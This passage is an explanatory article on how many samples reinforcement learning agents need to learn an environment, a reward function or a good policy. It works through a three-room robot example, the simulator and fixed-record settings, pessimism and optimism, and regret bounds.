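# Learning Environments and Reward Functions from Finite Samples

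## What it means to learn an environment from samples

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act, observe the results, and change their behaviour to collect more reward. Examples of agents include a program that improves at a game by playing it, a warehouse robot, and a language model that its developers fine-tune by grading its answers. An agent usually starts without a description of its environment, so it has to learn from experience what its actions do and which results earn reward. Gathering that experience can take machine time or money, and in a clinical trial it can put patients' health at risk.

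Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that early theory described what happens as the number of samples goes to infinity, which is of limited help in working out how much data an agent needs. Most of the finite-sample theory dates from the last ten to twenty years. Its basic question is how many interactions are enough to reach a stated accuracy, although for some environments and some kinds of data, no number is enough.

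### A robot in three rooms

Most of this theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. The reward function scores how good each state and action is for the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

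Suppose a robot moves among a dock, a hall and a workshop, which lie in a row. It can advance towards the workshop or retreat towards the dock. Its wheels slip on one advance in five, and it stays where it is. Every step it begins in the workshop earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn nothing.

| Room | Action | Next room | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | advance | hall 0.8, dock 0.2 | 0 |
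| Dock | retreat | dock 1 | 0 |
| Hall | advance | workshop 0.8, hall 0.2 | 0 |
| Hall | retreat | dock 1 | 0 |
| Workshop | advance | workshop 1 | 1 |
| Workshop | retreat | hall 1 | 1 |

A policy, such as "always advance", is a rule that chooses an action from the current state or from the history so far. Its value is the total reward that the robot can expect from following it. A robot that runs forever would collect an infinite total, so theorists usually shrink later rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the workshop and always advances earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

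The values of the other rooms follow from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. For the hall this gives V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.78. The same calculation gives about 7.71 for the dock. No other policy does better from any of the three rooms, so "always advance" is the optimal policy.

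The 10 is also 1/(1 − γ), the "effective horizon", which roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in about seven steps. Many tasks instead have episodes with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discount, so the horizon is H. In a three-step episode that starts in the hall, always advancing earns 0 + 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76 on average.

### What there is to learn

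Now suppose the robot has never seen the table. "Learning the environment" could mean estimating the transition and reward functions, estimating the value of some policy, or finding a good policy. These can require very different numbers of samples, though people often treat them as the same problem.

The robot can find the right policy here even with a poor estimate of the slip rate, because advancing is best as long as it works at all. But its value estimate will still be inaccurate. If it estimates that an advance succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 80%, it will calculate the value of the dock as 7.45 instead of 7.71.

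The targets differ more in how many samples they need as the environment grows. With S states and A actions, the transition function has S²A entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture by Jamieson, shows that learning one near-optimal policy takes only on the order of SA samples, although the size of the transition function suggests S²A. Chen and colleagues need only on the order of S samples to evaluate a single fixed policy. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, S²A is 10 million, SA is 10,000 and S is 1,000, before the factors for accuracy and horizon.

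The saving comes from the Bellman equation, where the transition probabilities for a given state and action matter only through the average value of the next state. Estimating the average of a bounded quantity takes about as many samples with three possible next states as with three thousand.

Targets that take fewer samples to learn also have fewer uses. An agent that has estimated the whole transition function has a world model, which it can use to predict the results of actions and to plan for a different reward without collecting new data. A robot that has learned only "always advance" has to start learning again if the owner moves the work to the dock.

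Learning the rewards takes few extra samples if the agent observes a number after each action. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, find that unknown random rewards contribute only lower-order terms to their bounds, and Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function. Errors in the reward function do, however, build up over time. If every reward is off by at most 0.01, a policy's value can be off by 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.1 at γ = 0.9. Learning rewards is a different problem when the agent never sees the number and has to infer it from what people do or say.

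### The price of one probability

The simplest case is a single entry of the table. The robot wants the probability that an advance from the hall succeeds, and it can try as often as it likes. Hoeffding's inequality, the basic tool of the field, bounds how far the average of N independent samples can stray from the true mean when the samples lie in a known range. For samples that are either 0 or 1, the observed frequency lies within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

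N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, both are 0.05, and the formula gives 3.689/0.005, or 738 trials after rounding up. Halving the error to 0.025 takes 2,952 trials, four times as many, because the formula squares ε. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra trials. Cutting the failure probability a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, increases the number of trials from 738 to only 1,659.

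Because of the same logarithm, the number of trials needed for each estimate grows slowly with the number of estimates. To be 95% confident that all 18 estimated entries of the robot's transition function are within 0.05 of their true values, we replace 2/δ with 2 × 18/δ. This gives 1,316 trials for each of the six pairs of room and action, or 7,896 in total.

An error of 0.05 is small for an event with probability 0.8 but too large to be useful for one with probability 0.001, since a learner that has never seen the rare event and estimates its probability as zero already meets that standard. These figures also rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance. When outcomes vary little, sharper inequalities give smaller figures.

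A lower bound limits how far a better method could improve on 738 samples. It is a number of samples below which every method fails in at least one environment. The usual proof picks two environments that differ just enough to matter and shows that their data look too much alike to tell apart reliably. Suppose the success probability is either 0.5 or 0.6. Any estimate with an error below 0.05 in both cases would distinguish them. A standard two-hypothesis bound, which Chen and colleagues include among their tools, implies that no test can do this with 95% reliability from fewer than 81 trials. For 0.5 against 0.55, the bound is 324. A better method might therefore need fewer than 738 samples, but no method can avoid the fourfold increase when the difference is halved.

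A minimax bound generalizes this idea to the number of samples that the best possible algorithm needs in the worst environment of a class. A particular environment in the class may need far fewer. The robot's rooms are easy because almost any data lead to the right policy.

### What counts as having learned

The standard guarantee for learning a policy is called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines a policy as accurate enough if its value is within ε of the optimal value from every state. Under a PAC guarantee, the learner must output such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of sampled interactions it needs to meet this guarantee.

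A PAC guarantee of this kind does not account for how much reward the agent loses while it is learning. Regret measures this loss as the total gap, over all episodes or steps so far, between the reward a reference policy would have earned and the reward the agent earns. The reference policy is usually the optimal one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

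*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) describes weaknesses in both measures. Its version of PAC counts the episodes in which the agent falls short of optimal by more than ε, and requires that count to stay below a fixed bound with probability at least 1 − δ. An agent can meet this requirement and still fall short by ε/2 in every episode, and many PAC algorithms do stop improving once they are good enough. Regret does not distinguish a few severe losses from many small ones. In drug treatment, for example, rare severe complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same regret. An algorithm with the best possible regret may also keep giving some patients the worst treatment indefinitely, though less and less often.

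Dann and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound on the number of mistakes larger than ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than time, even when the environment is just two slot machines. An algorithm with a finite PAC bound must, with high probability, stop playing the machine that looks worse. There is some chance that early bad luck misled it about which machine is worse, and then it loses the same amount on every later play. Dann and colleagues propose a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, in which one guarantee covers every ε simultaneously. With high probability, an algorithm that meets this standard converges to the optimal policy and satisfies a regret bound.

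A regret bound is often enough to produce a single good policy. Suppose an agent's expected regret over 10,000 episodes, all from the same starting state, is 100. Its average shortfall from the optimal policy is then 0.01 per episode. By Markov's inequality, a policy picked at random from the 10,000 has a shortfall of at most 0.1 with probability at least 90%. Chen and colleagues use this argument to turn regret bounds into PAC bounds.

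### Where the samples come from

The figure of 738 trials assumes that the robot can try again from the hall any number of times. This requires simulator access, the ability to draw a next state from any chosen state and action. The technical literature calls this a generative model, which here does not mean a program that generates text or images. Some fields, such as robotics and autonomous driving, have simulators, but results about real streets then depend on how well the simulator matches them. In theoretical work, simulator access is mainly a baseline, because it removes the problem of exploring and leaves only the statistical problem.

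An agent that learns from its own actions has to reach a state before it can sample it. After each successful advance from the hall, the robot must retreat from the workshop before it can try again. It also has to decide whether to use a step to gather information or to earn reward. Since each sample depends on earlier decisions, the samples are no longer independent, and the proofs need versions of Hoeffding's inequality that allow for dependence.

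In the remaining case, the learner has only a fixed record that someone else made, such as hospital files or the logs of an earlier robot, and cannot collect more data. The results depend mainly on coverage, which is how well the data include the behaviour one wants to learn or evaluate.

### What more data cannot fix

A quantity is identifiable if the data would determine it in the limit of infinitely many samples. If the earlier robot never retreated from the workshop, its log contains nothing about what retreating from there does, and a log a million times longer from the same policy would not help. That entry of the transition function is not identifiable. This is different from needing many samples. The probability that a door opens is identifiable even if it opens only once in a million tries, and a robot with simulator access can eventually measure it. Learning an unidentifiable quantity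 requires a different kind of data or an added assumption.

A related failure occurs when the true environment is not among the hypotheses the learner considers. The assumption that it is among them is called realizability. Our robot considers every possible transition function on three rooms, but suppose its wheels slip more when the battery is low. The next room then also depends on the battery level, which the three states leave out, so none of the robot's hypotheses is correct. More samples will give it a precise average over full and empty batteries, but that average may be wrong on every trip.

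Nearly all the guarantees above assume realizability, which is a strong assumption outside small examples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the foundations of agent theory, gives a reason to doubt it for real agents. A real agent is part of the world, so its models must fit inside the world they describe. A complete model of the environment would have to include the agent and the model itself.

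### Getting from one state to another

For an agent that learns by acting, it also matters whether it can get back from wherever its experiments take it. In a communicating environment, every state can be reached from every other state, as is true of the robot's rooms. Auer and colleagues proposed the diameter to measure how easy it is to get between states. For each pair of states, the fastest policy takes some expected number of steps to get from the first to the second, and the diameter is the largest of these numbers. The robot needs an average of 1.25 steps per room to get from the dock to the workshop, or 2.5 in total, and 2 steps to get back, so the diameter is 2.5. If an advance from the hall succeeded only once in a hundred tries, the diameter would be 101.25.

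An agent that tries an unfamiliar action may land in a bad part of the environment and lose reward for about as many steps as the diameter before it gets out. Auer and colleagues therefore think that a finite diameter is necessary for interesting regret bounds against an optimal policy. The diameter is finite exactly when the environment is communicating, a standard fact that *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) restates. If the dock had a latch that kept a robot from ever leaving, the dock would be a trap and the diameter would be infinite. These problems don't arise with simulator access, because the learner can start each trial in any state.

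Agent theory needs these results because it rarely studies agents that already know their surroundings. *Embedded Agency* starts from the wish to build a system that pursues a real-world goal and has to work out for itself many things its designers do not know. A prediction that such a system will come to act well is a claim about learnability. That claim is definite only once someone specifies which environments it covers, what data the system will get, and how much loss is acceptable along the way.

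## Learning from a simulator or a fixed record

A learner with simulator access can try any action in any state any number of times. The simplest way to use this access is the plug-in method, in which the learner estimates the environment and then plans as if the estimate were exact. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) call this "certainty equivalence" in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*. Despite this simplification, no other method needs a smaller order of samples in the worst case.

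### Count, then plan

For the robot with three rooms, the method works like this:

1. Draw n next states from the simulator for each of the six pairs of room and action.
2. Count where they ended up. If 70 of 100 advances from the hall reached the workshop, the estimated probability is 0.7.
3. Write the estimates into a table together with the rewards. This table is a complete MDP in its own right, the empirical MDP.
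4. Solve the empirical MDP with the Bellman equation and output its optimal policy. This takes computing time but no further samples.

The total cost is SA × n samples, so everything depends on how large n has to be.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues explain why this works for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They pick one sampled outcome for each combination of room, action and step. Together these outcomes define a world without randomness, where any policy's total reward is easy to calculate. In a three-step episode the robot has 18 such combinations, so two samples of each yield 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different worlds. A policy's value in the empirical MDP is its average total reward over all these worlds. The worlds share samples, so they are not independent, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent variables still applies.

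### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Jamieson derives an exact formula, the simulation lemma, for how errors in the transition estimates reach the values. For a fixed policy it reads

V − V̂ = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V.

P holds the true transition probabilities under the policy, and V holds the true values. Hats mark the same quantities in the empirical MDP, and I is the identity matrix. The term (P − P̂)V is the one-step error, the error in the average value of the next state. The inverse matrix sums the discounted one-step errors over all future steps as the policy runs in the empirical MDP.

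Suppose the robot estimates that advances succeed 70% of the time, when the true rate is 80%. The one-step error is 0.1 × (10 − 8.78), or 0.122, in the hall and 0.1 × (8.78 − 7.71), or 0.107, in the dock. In the empirical MDP, a robot starting from the dock spends 1.37 discounted steps in the dock and 1.18 in the hall. The formula gives 0.9 × (1.37 × 0.107 + 1.18 × 0.122) = 0.26, which is the difference between the dock's true value of 7.71 and the estimate of 7.45.

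The damage is limited because the error no longer matters once the robot reaches the workshop. In an environment where the error recurs at every step, a long horizon amplifies it twice. Values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so a small error in the transition probabilities can produce a large one-step error in value. These one-step errors accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The combined factor is 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. By this argument, guaranteeing a value error below 10 at γ = 0.99 requires the absolute errors in each row of the transition table to add up to less than 0.001.

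The number of samples needed grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. The reasoning above gives an exponent of four, because the number of samples grows with the square of the required precision and the calculation assumed that the value of the next state is as uncertain as possible at every step. That cannot happen. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so its variance is at most of order 1/(1 − γ)², and the variances from the individual steps add up to this total. A run has about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the average variance per step is at most about 1/(1 − γ). Proofs that use this fact reduce the exponent from four to three.

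### A wrong model and a good policy

The number of states affects the sample requirement in a similar way. A row of the transition table has S entries, and after n samples their absolute errors add up to roughly √(S/n). Keeping that sum below a fixed level takes n proportional to S, so the SA rows together need on the order of S²A samples. The extra samples are useful because, as Jamieson shows, an empirical MDP with rows this accurate gives accurate values for every policy at once.

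Finding one good policy requires far fewer samples. Planning depends mainly on the expected optimal value of the next state. The optimal values don't depend on the samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and n grows only with the logarithm of SA.

Suppose an action sends the robot to one of a million equally likely rooms, and the learner samples the action 10,000 times. At least 99% of the rooms never appear, so the estimate assigns them probability zero. The absolute errors in the estimated probabilities add up to at least 1.98, out of a maximum of 2, so the estimate is almost worthless as a description of the environment. But if the rooms' values lie between 0 and 10, their sample average is within 0.14 of the true average with 95% confidence, and that may be enough for planning.

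Such a model can also be used for other reward functions. If the robot's owner lists K of them before sampling starts, extending the guarantee to the whole list only adds log K to the logarithm. A guarantee for every possible reward function again requires on the order of S²A samples.

Unknown rewards make learning only slightly harder if the learner observes them, because it has only SA averages to estimate and the horizon multiplies reward errors once, rather than twice as it does transition errors. With 127,000 samples of each of 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, reward errors change a policy's value by at most 0.65 out of a maximum of 100, with 95% confidence. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also find that estimating random rewards does not change the order of their bounds.

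### One better action among a thousand

To show that no method can do better, theorists hide one slightly better action among about SA candidates. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, use an environment in which every state but one gives a reward of 1 per step. Each action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to the last state, which gives no reward and has no exit. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary action moves the agent there 1% of the time and has a value of 50.25. The hidden action does so less often, and its value is 10 higher if the probability is 0.67%.

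After n trials, the observed failure rate of an ordinary action is typically off by about √(0.0099/n). This error shrinks to the size of the difference, 0.33 percentage points, after about 890 trials. Even then, some of the thousand ordinary actions will by luck look better than they are, so the learner needs several times as many trials. The logarithm of SA accounts for this increase. Trials of one action also give no information about the others, so the learner has to run this many trials for every action.

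The same arithmetic explains the third power of the horizon. The failure rate and the variance of a single trial are both about 1 − γ. A difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference in failure rate of order (1 − γ)²ε. Dividing the variance by the square of that difference gives 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) trials for each pair.

### Matching bounds, up to constants

Bounds of this form date from 2013, but the early guarantees for the plug-in method held only when ε was small. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, values can be as large as 100, but the 2013 analysis by Azar and colleagues covered ε only up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues raised this limit to 10 in 2020. Li and colleagues then covered the whole range, but they had to add small random amounts to the rewards.

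In November 2026, Zurek and Chen proved that the unmodified plug-in method finds an ε-optimal policy, for any meaningful ε, with a number of samples of order

SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

They also proved a lower bound of the same form, for values of ε up to about 1/54 of the largest possible value. The bound applies to non-adaptive sampling, where the learner decides in advance how often to try each pair. An adaptive learner could shift its samples towards actions that look promising.

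Such proofs are difficult because the learner's policy comes from the same samples as the errors, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. For each state, Agarwal and colleagues consider a copy of the empirical MDP in which that state has no exit and gives just enough reward to keep its value the same. The copy does not use the samples from that state, so those samples can serve as independent evidence. The right reward still depends on the samples to some extent, and earlier proofs handled this by checking a fine grid of possible rewards, which added logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen need only two rewards, one too low and one too high, because the relevant error always increases with the reward.

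They also settled the case in which the goal is the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. Here ε is a loss per step, and the horizon drops out of the formula. The order of the cost is

SA × span × log(SA/δ) / ε²  or  SA × diameter × log(SA/δ) / ε²,

depending on which quantity describes the class of environments. The span measures how much total reward a bad starting state costs compared with a good one, if the agent behaves optimally from then on. The robot needs 2.5 steps on average to get from the dock to the workshop and earns nothing on the way, so its span is 2.5, the same as its diameter. If every room paid the same, the starting room would not matter and the span would be 0, while the diameter would still be 2.5. The span is never larger than the diameter, so the span formula gives the better guarantee (it holds for spans of at least 1). To achieve it, however, Zurek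 and Chen plan with a discount factor that they calculate from a known limit on the span. Planning directly for the average reward needs no such knowledge, but its guarantee depends on the diameter.

While working on the lower bound, Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof that the field had relied on since 2013. Azar and colleagues had argued that an estimate for one state-action pair need only use samples from that pair. But in their examples, several pairs share an unknown parameter, so samples from one give information about the others. They also treated errors at different pairs as independent once the number of samples at each is known, but adaptive sampling can break that independence. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues were still using this bound as their benchmark in 2025.

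Another lower bound, by Feng and colleagues, establishes the main factor, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), even for adaptive sampling, but with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). It remains unproved whether adaptive learners also need the extra samples implied by the logarithm of SA.

Other settings require somewhat more samples. If an episode has H steps and the transition function may differ at each one, the learner has to estimate each step's function separately, and Chen and colleagues give a total of order SAH⁴/ε² samples. Q-learning, a classic method that saves memory by not storing a transition table, keeps one running estimate of long-term reward for each state and action. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the third.

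### A hundred states and a hundred billion samples

An environment with 100 states and 10 actions is tiny compared with real tasks. If γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and a policy is good enough when it loses at most 10 out of a possible 100, the formula in Zurek and Chen's theorem gives about 1.3 × 10⁸ samples without its constant. The constant is 37², or 1,369, which raises the figure to about 1.7 × 10¹¹. A robot that takes one step per second would need about 4 years to collect the smaller number of samples and about 5,500 years to collect the larger.

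| Calculation | Allowed loss | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp formula without its constant | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Sharp formula with its constant | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Simple S²A argument with its constants | 10 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Sharp formula with its constant | 1 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Lower bound | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁵ |

The third row comes from writing out the constants in Jamieson's argument for accurate rows. Ignoring constants, the sharp analysis improves on it by a factor of S/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 here. With the constants included, the improvement is less than fourfold, though it becomes much larger for larger environments and longer horizons.

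The last two rows show how far apart two bounds that match "up to constants" can be. The comparison uses a loss of 1 because the lower bound does not cover a loss as large as 10. The number of samples needed in the worst case is somewhere between 110,000 and 17 trillion, and the upper figure is more than a hundred million times the lower. Much of this gap probably comes from how the proofs work. Zurek and Chen say, in discussing their average-reward result, that they did not try to optimize the constants.

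The worst case is also not necessarily typical. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the environments that reach the lower bound have to depend on γ, as the 1% failure rate above does. They study environments that "mix", meaning that under any policy the agent's location soon stops depending on where it started. If this takes about t steps, and t is no longer than the effective horizon, the number of samples needed is of order SAt/((1 − γ)²ε²). With a mixing time of 10 steps, the example would need about a tenth of the samples. The robot's three rooms don't mix, since a robot that retreats in the dock and advances in the workshop can stay in either forever.

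Worst-case bounds are therefore a poor way to estimate how many samples a particular project needs. They are much better at showing how that number scales. Halving the allowed loss quadruples the number of samples, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by eight.

### Planning from someone else's data

A learner working from a fixed record cannot choose what to sample. The usual difficulty, as Chi and colleagues describe it, is that the policy that produced the record was not optimal, so the record may contain few examples of the actions that matter most.

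The plug-in method can fail badly when a fixed record leaves out some actions. Suppose an earlier robot made thousands of trips from the dock to the workshop and always advanced. Its log gives accurate estimates for advancing and none for retreating. The learner has to fill the empty rows, so it assigns each room a probability of one third. In the resulting empirical MDP, retreating from the dock has a one-in-three chance of leading straight to the workshop, and its estimated value is 8.05, against 7.71 for advancing. The learned policy therefore retreats from the dock, and the robot stays there forever, earning nothing.

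The planner chooses whatever has the highest estimated value, so it tends to select overestimates. An agent that can explore would soon discover the mistake, which is why exploration algorithms often overrate unfamiliar actions on purpose. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why overrating them is counterproductive with a fixed record, where the policy is not tested until it is deployed.

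The remedy, called the pessimism principle, is to lower each estimate according to how uncertain it is. In the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse, the learner counts transitions and solves the Bellman equation as before, but subtracts a penalty for each state and action at every round of the calculation. The penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the record. It also depends on how much the value of the next state varies, and the guarantee is weaker without this dependence. For a pair that never appears, the penalty is large enough to reduce the estimate to zero. The robot's learner then gives retreating a value of 0 and advancing a value close to 7.71, so the robot advances.

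### How much the record has to cover

A one-step choice shows what pessimism can guarantee. Suppose a clinic's files contain 1,000 patients who took one drug, of whom 80% recovered, and three who took another, all of whom recovered. A learner that uses only the average recovery rates prescribes the second drug. Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence for both drugs together, gives penalties of 0.047 and 0.855. Subtracting these from the averages gives pessimistic estimates of 0.753 and 0.145, so a pessimistic learner prescribes the first drug.

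The loss from this choice is at most twice the penalty of the best drug. If the first drug is best, the loss is at most 0.094, however little the files contain about the second. If the second drug is best, the limit is 1.71, which guarantees nothing because recovery rates lie between 0 and 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in general, pessimism lets the learner compete with any single policy that the record covers well, while the usual guarantees without pessimism require a record that covers every policy.

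The coverage coefficient, C*, known in the technical literature as the single-policy concentrability coefficient, expresses this as a number. For a one-step choice, it is 1 divided by the share of the record that concerns the best action. In the clinic, it is about 1 if the common drug is best and about 334 if the rare one is. With many states, it measures the mismatch between the situations an optimal policy would encounter and those in the record.

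Chen and colleagues show that the pessimistic algorithm needs a record of order

S C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. This is the simulator bound with C* in place of A. In the example with 100 states, the formula without constants or logarithms gives 10⁷ samples when C* is 10, the same as with a simulator. An expert's record with C* near 1 would need only a tenth of that, because the learner need not work out for itself which actions are worth considering. If C* is 1,000, the figure rises to 10⁹. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this order, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats the question as settled for methods that estimate a model.

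The comparison with the simulator makes the record look slightly better than it is. The bound for a record guarantees a good policy only on average over a chosen distribution of starting states, while the simulator bound guarantees one from every starting state. The bound for a record also assumes that the recorded transitions are independent samples and that the learner knows the reward for every step.

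A more practical problem is that nobody can compute C* from the record, because it depends on what the unknown optimal policy does. The algorithm doesn't need C*, but without it the user learns only that the policy is probably at least as good as the pessimistic estimate, not how much better another policy might have been.

If the record leaves out something that every good policy does, C* and the bound are both infinite. Pessimism still keeps the learner from acting on groundless estimates, but it cannot help the learner find the missing policy. Suppose the earlier robot always retreated. Every recorded step earned nothing, and the penalty lowers the estimate for advancing to zero as well, so the learner has no reason to send the robot to the workshop.

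A better algorithm can't make up for actions missing from a fixed record. If one missing action leads to a steady reward and another to nothing, the record would be the same with their outcomes swapped. Any rule for choosing between them therefore picks the rewarding action at most half the time in at least one of the two cases. An agent that could try both actions might need only a few attempts to find the better one.

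## Learning by exploring

An agent that learns by acting gets samples only from the states it reaches. It doesn't know in advance which states it will reach, and reaching some states may take a long sequence of correct actions. In the setting that theorists have studied most, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode, it picks a policy using everything it has seen so far. Every episode starts from the same state or from a state drawn from a fixed distribution.

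### The combination lock

The combination lock is the classic example of how exploring can fail. It has two states, on track and off track, and two actions, left and right. The agent starts each episode on track. At every step, one action keeps it there and the other sends it off track for the rest of the episode. The correct action can differ from step to step. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes 40 correct choices in a row, and nothing otherwise.

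With simulator access, the lock is easy. The learner puts the agent on track at each of the 40 steps and tries both actions, which takes 80 samples. An agent that has to play from the start and chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) episodes, which would take about 35 years at a thousand episodes per second. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such a lock to prove that the number of episodes needed to explore from scratch can grow exponentially with the horizon. Random play on a row of slot machines only wastes some time, but *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls it disastrous for a problem like the lock.

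A failed episode doesn't show the agent where it went wrong, because it earns zero whether the first mistake came at step 1 or at step 39. Q-learning with occasional random actions has the same problem. If its reward estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent happens to hit the whole sequence, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out for a similar lock. Yet according to *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), nearly all the standard algorithms used in practice relied on some form of random exploration.

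Random exploration can be enough in easier environments. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties that guarantee this, partly to explain why such methods do well on common benchmarks. The robot with three rooms is in an easy environment, where choosing at random gets it from the dock to the workshop in about 8 steps on average. With 41 rooms in a row, choosing at random would take about 376,000 steps, while always advancing would take 50. Random choices would take so long because the robot's wheels sometimes slip when it advances but never when it retreats.

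### Acting on optimistic estimates

The usual remedy is optimism, which Lai and Robbins introduced for slot machines in 1985. It reverses the pessimism principle. In the clinic with two drugs, a learner that will treat new patients can add the penalties to the recovery rates as a bonus instead of subtracting them. The first drug then scores 0.847. The second drug, which only three patients have taken, scores 1, the highest possible rate, so the next patients get it.

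Suppose the second drug really cures only half of those who take it. Once 19 patients have taken it and about half have recovered, its score is 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84, and the learner goes back to the first drug. If the second drug is instead better than the first, the learner keeps prescribing it and patients benefit.

With many states, the agent has to plan its way to whatever it wants to test. The algorithm UCB-VI does this as follows:

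1. Count how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step, and where it ended up. The counts give an estimated transition function.
2. Give every combination of state, action and step a bonus that shrinks as its count N grows. In the simplest version the bonus is proportional to H/√N.
3. Plan backwards from the last step as if the bonuses were real rewards. The value of an action is its reward, plus the estimated average value of the next state, plus the bonus. Cap the total at H, the most an episode can pay when each step pays at most 1.
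4. Play one episode with the policy that looks best.
5. Add the new transitions to the counts and start again from step 2.

Planning carries the bonuses backwards, so an untried action at step 30 raises the estimated value of the 29 choices that lead to it. The agent then heads for that action, whereas random play would reach it only by chance.

If the agent knows that the lock involves no chance, it needs to try each action only once in each state. There are 158 combinations of state and action, two at the first step and four at each of the other 39. As long as the agent's plan includes an untried combination, the agent learns at least one new fact by playing the episode. Once the plan includes no untried combinations, it is correct. The agent therefore opens the lock by episode 159. When transitions are random, one try is not enough, and the bonuses have to shrink gradually.

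### Why optimism limits the loss

The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the planned value is at least the true optimal value. If the policy is worth as much as planned, it is optimal. If it is worth less, the difference comes from combinations whose estimates were still uncertain, and visiting them makes those estimates more accurate.

This argument also bounds the total regret, which is at most about the sum of the bonuses that the agent meets along the way. In the sharper version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each bonus is roughly √(variance/N), where the variance is that of the next state's value. Two facts limit the sum:

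- Successive visits to one combination contribute 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to the sum of 1/N, which grows only logarithmically. There are SAH combinations, so the whole sum is of order SAH.
- The variances within one episode add up to at most H², because the total reward lies between 0 and H. A similar argument removed a factor of the horizon from the simulator bounds. Over K episodes the variances add up to at most about KH².

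The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the two into √(SAH × KH²), or √(SAH³K), apart from logarithms.

### From E3 to MVP

E3, which Kearns and Singh published in 1998, was the first algorithm with a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the agent falls well short of optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz followed with a simpler one, R-max, which treats a state as unknown until the agent has sampled it often enough. R-max assigns unknown states the highest possible reward, so the agent keeps going to them until they are known.

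The early guarantees for R-max grew with S², whereas a 2006 variant of Q-learning that stores no transition table had a guarantee that grew only with S. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that an algorithm can keep a model without this disadvantage. The paper's modified R-max keeps collecting fresh batches of samples for each state and action, updates the model when the change is significant, and has a guarantee that also grows only with S, up to logarithmic factors.

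Auer and colleagues applied optimism to the whole model. Their algorithm, UCRL2, considers every transition function that is consistent with the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. In episodic problems, however, its regret bound is at least H√S times larger than necessary. Azar, Osband and Munos improved on this in 2017 with UCB-VI, which adds the bonuses to the values directly. Its regret is of order

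√(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

The first term has the best possible order. The second term does not grow with K, but it dominates until K reaches about S³AH³. Researchers call this minimum number of episodes the burn-in cost. For 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it is about 10¹³ episodes.

Several groups tried to reduce the burn-in cost. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares their results, some of which appear below. UCB-Advantage and UCBMQ are variants of Q-learning, and MVP is a close relative of UCB-VI.

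| Algorithm | Burn-in cost in episodes | With S = 100, A = 10, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | S³AH³ | 10¹³ |
| UCB-Advantage | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁷⁰ |
| UCBMQ | SAH⁵ | 10¹³ |
| MVP, original version | S³AH | 10⁹ |
| MVP, modified version | none | none |

The last row is the result of Zhang and colleagues themselves. They proved that a modified MVP has regret of order

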